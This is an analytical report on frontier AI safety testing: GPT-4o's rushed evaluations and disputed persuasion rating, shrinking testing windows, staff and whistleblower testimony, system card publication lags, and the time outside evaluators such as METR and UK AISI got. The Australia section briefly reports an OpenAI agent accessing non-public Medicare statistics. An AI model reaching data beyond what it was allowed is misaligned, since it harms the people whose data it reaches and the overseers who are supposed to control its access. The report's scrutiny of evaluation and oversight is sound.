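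The number of separate witnesses is still unclear. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed the account independently, meaning that Fortune had talked to its own sources. Those sources may have been the same people who talked to the Journal or the Post, since only a limited number of employees can have known how the tests went. Together, the three accounts are therefore stronger evidence than one report, but probably weaker than three independent ones.

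Murati's role shows how release decisions could work differently in practice than on paper. Formally, the Safety Advisory Group advised OpenAI's leaders, but in these accounts safety staff who wanted a delay went to Murati, the chief technology officer, who had granted delays before. According to Beebom's summary, she had also held back SearchGPT, a search product, and ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode because they weren't ready. Her power to delay releases seems to have depended partly on her personally, and she left OpenAI that autumn. The accounts don't show whether she chose the GPT-4o date, agreed to it, or merely told the safety teams what others had decided.

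Kahn and colleagues also reported a dispute over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. They wrote that many staff thought o1 was not ready, but that Altman pushed to launch it anyway, partly to impress investors during a funding round. The details come largely from one source, so this account is less certain than the one about GPT-4o. In response, OpenAI supplied a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board committee that oversees safety, who said the release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations". Both were named and well placed to know what the committee had seen, but they were defending a release that their own committee was responsible for overseeing. The part of their statement that Fortune printed doesn't address whether staff had objected.

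### The persuasion rating

The dispute over persuasion is the most serious because OpenAI may have released a model that its own rules would have blocked. Those rules allowed release only if a model rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, a limit also printed on o1's scorecard (OpenAI, 2024). According to one of Fortune's sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the persuasion threshold, and told others at the company that it might deserve a "high" rating.

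In its published results, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four categories and "borderline medium" for persuasion, and said the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluations. DT Next reported that OpenAI tested persuasion by comparing the effect of articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o on people's opinions about selected political topics with that of articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 cases. That result put the model's text marginally in the medium band under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, while its voice stayed in the low band.

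The published score is therefore near the bottom of the medium band, and the researcher's result would have been above the top of it. With a gap that wide, either the two sets of tests measured different things or one of them was wrong. OpenAI told Fortune that the later tests had a methodological flaw, but didn't explain the flaw in its reported reply. OpenAI may be right, but if staff had no time to double-check the original tests, those could have been wrong too. According to Beebom's summary, researchers worked on a fix after the release. That would be odd if only the later tests were flawed, though Beebom doesn't say what they were fixing.

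OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is decent evidence that the model didn't cause a sudden, visible disaster, but we can learn little from it about persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report it.

The question may never be settled, because OpenAI has little reason to publish the later GPT-4o tests or repeat them. It removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, so the framework no longer requires it to rate its models for that risk. When OpenAI made the change, an outside safety researcher told Fortune that the risk is hard to evaluate before a model is deployed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake.

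### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI and its critics both say that staff did the catastrophic-risk evaluations in about a week, that the schedule was tight and the work stressful, and that OpenAI judged at the time that GPT-4o was safe to launch. OpenAI has also accepted that it should allow more time. No one has disputed the report of the party invitation, but that doesn't confirm it.

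| Question | Anonymous staff | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Were the tests finished by launch? | Not entirely finished or verified (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, a week was enough (Preparedness representative) |
| What determined the date? | Mainly Google's conference on 14 May | Only its own safety and readiness processes |
| What was the right persuasion rating? | Possibly "high", according to later tests | "Medium", because the later tests had a flaw |
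| Was the process good enough? | No: "We basically failed at the process" | It cut no corners, though its representative said this was "not the best way" |

The first disagreement may be partly about wording. Both sides would be telling the truth if testers had run every evaluation by the launch but had not checked the results. Unchecked results are less useful for a launch decision, though, and the Safety Advisory Group had little time to spot mistakes.

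### Six months against days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times made a broader claim in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people and reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, while sources said the schedule for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, left less than a week. Someone testing o3 called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

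The six-month and one-week figures, which would imply a cut of about 96%, probably don't measure the same thing. GPT-4's six months covers nearly all the time between the end of its training and its launch, and Altman told the Senate that this time included work on improving the model. The days reported for o3 seem to be the time testers had with one version. The choice of measure matters a lot for GPT-4o, whose testing period was about a week for the Preparedness evaluations and about ten weeks for the earliest outside red teamers. Windows Central wrote that GPT-4's testers had "up to" six months, which suggests that some had less. Comparing the longest period for one model with the shortest for another would exaggerate the fall.

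The version tested may also differ from the version released. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee objected that OpenAI tests checkpoints it is still developing. OpenAI replied that these are nearly identical to the models it releases. GPT-4's testers can't have had the final version for six months either, because OpenAI was still improving the model during that time. A company can avoid this problem by finishing a model and delaying its release while people test it. Otherwise, testers get either a long time with an early version or a short time with the final one. Delaying the release costs money and may let a rival launch first, so it is the option companies are under most pressure to avoid.

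OpenAI also said it had automated much of its testing. This is plausible, and automation could shorten the work without making it worse, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it helps most with dangers that someone has already written a test for. The newspaper's sources said that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only two months into testing, and testers who had a week would have missed anything that took that long to find. However, GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of model, and people who test its successors have a better idea of where to look. Automation also can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI still needed human evaluators in several cities for GPT-4o.

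OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, which means giving them extra training on a narrow task, to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times also reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Readers can check part of this claim in OpenAI's publications. The Decoder found that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in 2025, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point under his own name a few days later. He welcomed the updated Preparedness Framework overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the promise to test fine-tuned models. This charge is stronger than the one about shorter testing because it rests on comparing a written promise with published results.

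Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". He and the company defended its approach to fine-tuning tests, saying that no standard requires them and that OpenAI documents its methods openly. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". The spokesperson referred the newsletter to the new framework, which sets out what OpenAI tests and who reviews the results, but not how many days testers get. OpenAI didn't give its own figure for testing time in any of these replies, although it must know when each tester received each model.

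The Financial Times was probably right that testing periods had become shorter. OpenAI defended its testing by saying that automation makes it more efficient, which implies that the work now takes less time. It is much less certain how much shorter the periods became and how this affected safety, which depends on what testers would have found with more time.

### How much weight to give anonymous staff

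A reporter at a major newspaper usually knows who an anonymous source is and can check that the person works where they say they do. The reporter also asks the company for comment. In the Post's story, the company responded by describing the fallback plan and admitting that the timing was squeezed, neither of which the three critics had mentioned. Readers should examine the company's reply in such stories as closely as the accusation.

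OpenAI's staff also had ordinary reasons to stay anonymous. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and Fortune's feared breaking nondisclosure terms in their employment or exit agreements. In June 2024, several current and former employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. Their anonymity therefore doesn't suggest that the sources had something to hide, but it still prevents readers from judging their motives.

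The people who talk are also not typical, since staff rarely call reporters about a launch that went smoothly. Kahn and colleagues did find some contented employees, who hoped the departure of colleagues they considered too worried about safety would reduce conflict. But these employees were talking about changes at the company in general. The article includes no safety tester who thought the GPT-4o schedule was reasonable, though such testers may have existed. The nearest example is the Preparedness representative, who was speaking for the team.

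Even an honest source may know only part of what happened. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". A tester who worked 20-hour days knows how rushed the work was, but may not have heard about the fallback plan or the red teamers who started in March. Staff accounts are therefore better evidence of working conditions than of why leaders chose a launch date.

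Newspaper readers can't question these witnesses as a lawyer could. They can't ask when the party invitation went out, whether it named a date, when the testers received the final model, or who told Murati that the launch date could not change.

Named people in these stories can also seem closer to the events than they were. The Post quoted William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. It also quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had worked at Google DeepMind. He said the public had no meaningful assurance that companies follow their internal policies, which is an opinion about self-regulation, not testimony about OpenAI's tests.

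### How three investigations became a dozen reports

Most people who heard about these launches probably read a retelling. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) appeared on the same day as the Post's investigation but left out the fallback plan and the staff's expectation that GPT-4o would pass. Someone who read only that article would have thought worse of OpenAI than the Post's reporting justified. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* said OpenAI was testing to meet "regulatory obligations", but the Post had described voluntary commitments to the White House. Windows Central also covered the story, and none of these articles added a witness.

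The older claims were also repeated in coverage of later news. When Windows Central covered the Financial Times investigation in 2025, it added the party invitation from "a separate report", which was the Post's from the year before. The description was accurate, but readers who had already seen the Post's report, or Windows Central's own 2024 article, could easily have counted the same three people again. Some summaries broadened the claims. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said that OpenAI used to allow months for testing and now gives just days, which sounds like a general policy rather than the experience of eight people.

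Five articles quote or paraphrase the same post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch. Leike had helped lead the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable AI, and he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post appears in the Post, the Washington Examiner, Kahn and colleagues, Obsolete, and Nolan (2025). Nolan's article, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, dates his departure to "early 2024", which obscures how soon it followed the launch. However often it is repeated, the post is evidence of one man's view. That view deserves attention because he was senior and willing to be named, but the post is a general criticism and doesn't describe the GPT-4o tests.

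Nolan was reporting on The OpenAI Files, a collection that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. They drew on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, and called it the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Fortune called it a new report in its headline, though Nolan pointed out that the media had already published much of the material. Finding those same claims in the collection gave readers of the original stories no further reason to believe them.

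Readers can still use the Files to notice a pattern across several years or trace a claim to its original source. But the compilers were looking for concerns, so a long list of them is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's launches went well. Plaintiffs have since repeated some of the press accounts in lawsuits against OpenAI, where an anonymous remark can look like evidence before anyone has testified to it under oath.

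## Former staff before legislatures

People who leave an AI company can describe its launches under their own names, but until May 2024 those who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff for life from criticising the company and from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted on Willison's blog, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which Vox thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

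Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then obtained company documents, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Vox also described a letter, signed by Kwon, that told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Both men signed papers containing the threat, but they may not have read them, so the signatures don't prove that either knew about it.

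On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and would release them from the ban on criticism. It told CNBC that it would make an exception where the promise not to disparage was mutual. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Before that week, silence from former staff was poor evidence that they had been happy with OpenAI's launches. Afterwards most of them could give their opinion of a launch, but they were still bound by confidentiality, which could cover the e-mails and test results behind that opinion.

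In June 2024 current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop punishing such criticism financially;
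- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should first use the company's anonymous process, if it had an adequate one. Under their proposal, outsiders might therefore never hear about a launch dispute that the board had settled.

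### William Saunders

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders under oath. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly of Meta).

Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to control AI systems, and had resigned that February. His most concrete claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. He was describing his own workplace, and the claim is specific enough that he would have run a real risk by inventing it. But it concerns theft and doesn't help explain how OpenAI decided to release anything.

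He wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities. He gave no examples, so readers can't tell what he saw himself from what colleagues told him, and how much rigour is enough is partly a matter of opinion. The only release he discussed was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing and seven months after he left. He said o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Since he can't have worked on the finished model, he must have relied on OpenAI's publications or on other people for this claim.

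Saunders said more when senators questioned him, and Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, published the full exchange. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked whether companies reward staff for safety or for speed. Saunders answered that OpenAI often promises customers a date, and that the amount of safety work is "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship". Reporters' anonymous sources had said much the same about GPT-4o. Saunders left before that launch, so if he was speaking from experience, his answer is evidence that the practice was older than GPT-4o. But he didn't say how he knew, and a researcher might have heard about launch dates secondhand. Nobody asked him which launches he meant.

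### Helen Toner

Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, so she could speak about what directors learned, but she had not run any tests. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) states that "in some companies" launch dates dictate how much safety work staff can fit in. She named no company or launch and said that her testimony drew partly on her contacts in the industry, so the claim is best read as well-informed hearsay. She also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", but she described no event that had taught her this.

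When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. She added that people inside OpenAI doubted whether the company had fully kept its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o. Reporters had already covered both cases. GPT-4o came out six months after she left the board, so her testimony adds no firsthand evidence about it. The Indian launch is better supported, because she was a director at the time and was well placed to know if the reports were false. She later said more about that launch in a sworn deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

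Another of Toner's answers favoured the company. Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's assurance to the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI tests extensively and consults outside experts before every release. Toner agreed that one could accurately describe OpenAI that way, but said the question was how much testing is enough and who decides. She was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, so she had little reason to flatter him, which makes her concession credible. But Altman's assurance ruled out little, since OpenAI could have said the same of a launch with a week of testing.

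Between them, Saunders and Toner discussed three releases: o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 in India. Only the India release happened while the witness who raised it was still at OpenAI.

Mitchell testified that internal incentives at Google pushed developers to launch products quickly, and that careful thought about consequences didn't fit those incentives. She said she and her colleagues therefore designed the model card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses and performance, to be something a team could launch. She also said that staff who work on responsible AI are usually "left out of the room" when companies make critical decisions, but she gave no examples.

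### Why the oath helped so little

The risk of prosecution deters a witness only from false claims specific enough to be disproved. Confidentiality obligations tend to keep specific claims out of testimony. Toner said she would elaborate only as far as her obligations allowed. Much of what remained was general criticism, for which a witness could not be prosecuted even if it was unfair.

The format made this worse because senators had only five minutes each per round and also wanted to discuss watermarks, deepfakes, privacy and China. Learning how a company approved a launch would have taken many detailed questions about who received which results on which day.

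The committee had also chosen its witnesses. Blumenthal said all four had left AI companies because of concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. He and Hawley were promoting a framework for regulating the industry.

Some former insiders also have new interests. Harris was working for a group that helped write AI bills in California. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which Harris criticised during the hearing for continuing to host versions of an image model trained on child abuse material. Others have joined rivals. Fortune (2025) reported in April that twelve former OpenAI employees had asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic made a declaration against Altman. Anthropic gains when customers distrust OpenAI, though a researcher may have moved there because he already distrusted OpenAI.

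Hawley argued for listening to them anyway. He said the executives who had testified before always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying, and these witnesses had less reason to give a favourable account. They no longer needed a promotion or a good review. Those who still hold equity in their old company may lose money by criticising it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement even though refusing could have cost him his equity. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he knew how OpenAI made its release decisions.

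### New York, October 2026

Kokotajlo spoke to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, as did other former staff including Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), the former employees described a reckless culture at their companies.

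Reporters mostly quoted their forecasts and their views of company culture. Coxon could have been an unusually useful witness to release decisions, because his knowledge of Anthropic was only weeks old, while Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier. But Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that the council had scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers, which left little time to question anyone in detail about a launch.

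The council also heard current employees under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and that Musk's company SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. A council member asked her about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. Her answer may well have been true, but a company can limit what a hearing finds out, intentionally or not, by sending someone who wasn't involved in the events.

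Dwyer committed OpenAI to a standard, saying under oath that it should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's later conduct with that statement.

### Protection for whistleblowers

In 2024, Toner explained that rushing a safety test usually broke no law, so an employee who reported it had to guess whether any whistleblower statute applied. California has since closed part of this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous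 internal channel for reporting.

The act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If an employee in one of these roles reasonably believes that the company broke its own framework by releasing a model, they can therefore report a violation of the law, which was not possible when Saunders resigned. But the act doesn't protect someone who talks to a newspaper, and engineers outside the risk teams have to rely on more general laws.

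Federal protection is patchier. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but KSAT still described Congress as inactive on AI regulation in October 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some protection to staff at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including to a committee of Congress. That might cover someone who reports a false statement to investors about safety testing, but probably not someone who reports a hasty launch.

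New York's council is considering its own whistleblower protections and a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. Mitchell said in 2024 that people who speak up may lose their jobs and then be unable to afford a lawyer, and the money would help with that. But a company could also argue that the witness was after a reward.

### A serving executive in Sydney

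The day after the New York hearing, Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, but Altman declined to. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a publicly available address.

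Kwon opened with an apology, and later said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post the week before, so the committee did little to bring about the apology. His explanations were more informative. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the e-mail. That concession supports the case for compulsory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

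A former employee could have given those answers only if they had left within the previous few weeks. Kwon could also speak for the company about what it had changed. He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it understood an incident, and that it had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. The government can check the claim about the 48-hour alert against its own records.

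The hearing was about OpenAI's handling of an incident, but senior executives could answer the same kinds of questions about a launch, such as why they chose a date, who knew about a problem, and why nobody acted sooner, though they would not always know the answers. When a committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation," according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He was inferring what his colleagues had thought, and the people who decided to send the e-mail would have been better witnesses.

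## System card dates and testing periods as evidence

Outsiders can count the days between a model's release and the publication of its system card. Journalists and campaigners began citing this gap, the publication lag, to criticize AI companies in spring 2025, after Google and OpenAI each released a model without a card. But the dates only show when the public received a report. The people who approved the launch may have seen the results long before.

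GPT-4o has the longest lag in the table below. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI dated its system card 8 August. The lag is the rest of May, all of June and July, and the first eight days of August:

18 + 30 + 31 + 8 = 87 days

| Model | Release | System card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
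| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with a fuller version on 28 April | 22 days, or 34 to the fuller version |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Marked "last updated" 20 August 2025 | 42 days, if xAI first published it that day |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No card |
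| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | No public release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days |

The dates for GPT-5.4 Thinking come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and those for Astra come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the Astra card. The Gemini dates come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. TIME reported the same dates. The table leaves out launches with only one firm date, such as xAI's Grok 4.20, and has no 2026 launches by Google or Meta. Most of the 2025 launches are included because someone complained about them. The table therefore can't show which company is slowest or how long a typical lag is.

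Even these dates can be ambiguous. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for its Azure cloud customers, dates the model's release to 9 July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no card eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, so there may have been an earlier version. But TIME, in an article about a letter released on 29 August, wrote that xAI had not yet published any safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card, or xAI posted it later than the date printed on it.

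OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, either 23 days after release or on the same day, depending on whose access counts. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) dates the release to 2 February, when subscribers to its Pro plan got the tool. Willison recorded in *Deep research System Card* (2025) that OpenAI extended it to customers paying $20 a month on 25 February, the day the card came out. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had finished safety tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then did more testing before widening access. A card published on 2 February would have lacked that later work, though OpenAI could have published a shorter one and updated it.

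### How the companies explained late and missing cards

On 3 April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because it was "experimental". According to TIME, she said Google uses such rollouts to release a model in a limited way and collect feedback, had already run safety tests, and would publish a card at the production launch. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 16 April it published a card with a version labelled "preview". PauseAI describes that version as essentially the same model, which would mean that Google had changed little besides the label when it published the card.

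Google's first card had only a brief section on safety tests. The 28 April version was 17 pages long. According to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), eight of those pages covered frontier risks and half a page covered external evaluations. Google had planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after making the family generally available. Under this policy, a capable model can be in public use for months before the full report is due.

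On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests. The last request would help outsiders most, because a publication date alone doesn't show when anyone tested the model.

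Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. PauseAI's case about the delay is not conclusive, since neither of the two commitments it quotes sets a deadline for publishing, and PauseAI itself says only that Google broke the spirit of the first. Its other charge is stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in its risk assessments, but in April it didn't answer when reporters asked about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group picked Google because DeepMind is based in London, so the letter is not evidence that Google was worse than its rivals.

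The most informative result of the letter was Google's admission to TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after 25 March, so the institute's findings can't have influenced the decision to release the model. A spokesperson had said in August that Google's models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Most readers would take that to mean checks before release. Google's spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) in early April that the company completed its own internal tests before release, and the late card doesn't disprove this.

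OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that the model was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, the company's reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This has some merit, because a weaker model probably adds little danger when a stronger one is already public with good safeguards. But o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI also decided for itself where the frontier was, and outsiders would have needed the kind of results that a system card contains to check its judgment.

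OpenAI has a different reason for not publishing separate cards for its "Pro" models. The Pro version is the same model working through a problem several times in parallel, so OpenAI treats the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies", as it explained in its GPT-5 card. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author pointed out that the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They first presented this as new, then corrected the post when a reader showed them that Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro.

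That assumption is reasonable for a model far below a danger threshold. It is weaker for a model near one, because a modest gain could push the system over it. OpenAI accepted this when it ran separate biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI again relied on proxies but tested the Pro version separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had objected to the missing o3-pro card because he thought a system card should cover the whole system and not just the model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes the related point that, in research on AI, one model name can refer to quite different systems when tools, search and reasoning effort vary. A lag of zero for GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore applies to only one of the two products that OpenAI launched that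 day.

xAI's cards show why it isn't enough to record that a card exists. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company assessed malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which it published under its new trading name, it stated that the card's primary purpose was to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful. Microsoft, which sells access to the earlier Grok 4, ran its own tests and found that model less aligned than others it sells in the same way, with lower scores on safety. A seller has little reason to disparage its own stock, so the finding is credible, and a customer in July 2025 would have wanted to know it.

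The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of technology partners. Outsiders almost never get a long safety report on a launch that a company decided to restrict.

### How long outside evaluators had

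Testing periods are more direct evidence about the release decision than card dates, because they show how long testers had to find a problem. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that companies and evaluators have made public. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures need some caution, but most come with a quotation from a system card or an evaluator's report. The table gives the main testing periods for METR and the UK AISI, plus one for SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

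| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days, ending 3 days before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access on 10 July |
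| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week with an early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days with two checkpoints |

The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days make three weeks. Both figures are longer than the "less than a week" that the Financial Times's sources reported, but the two accounts can both be true because different testers got different amounts of time.

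METR's time with OpenAI's models increased between 2024 and August 2025, so testing periods did not shrink in every case. The UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout and shortest for Opus 4.6. However, the list covers only launches where someone disclosed a figure, and evaluators with very little time might be either more or less likely to disclose it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that reaches it, with exactly 20 working days between METR's first access and the launch. The three working days for Opus 4.6 are less than a sixth of the recommended time.

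Anthropic also gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo decided that it needed further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without one. This is better evidence than the day count that the schedule affected what outsiders could find out, and it comes from Anthropic's own system card rather than an anonymous complaint.

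Some of these evaluators didn't have the final version. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies also choose whether to share a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Without it, testers can't easily tell whether a model that refuses lacks the ability to help or has only been trained to refuse.

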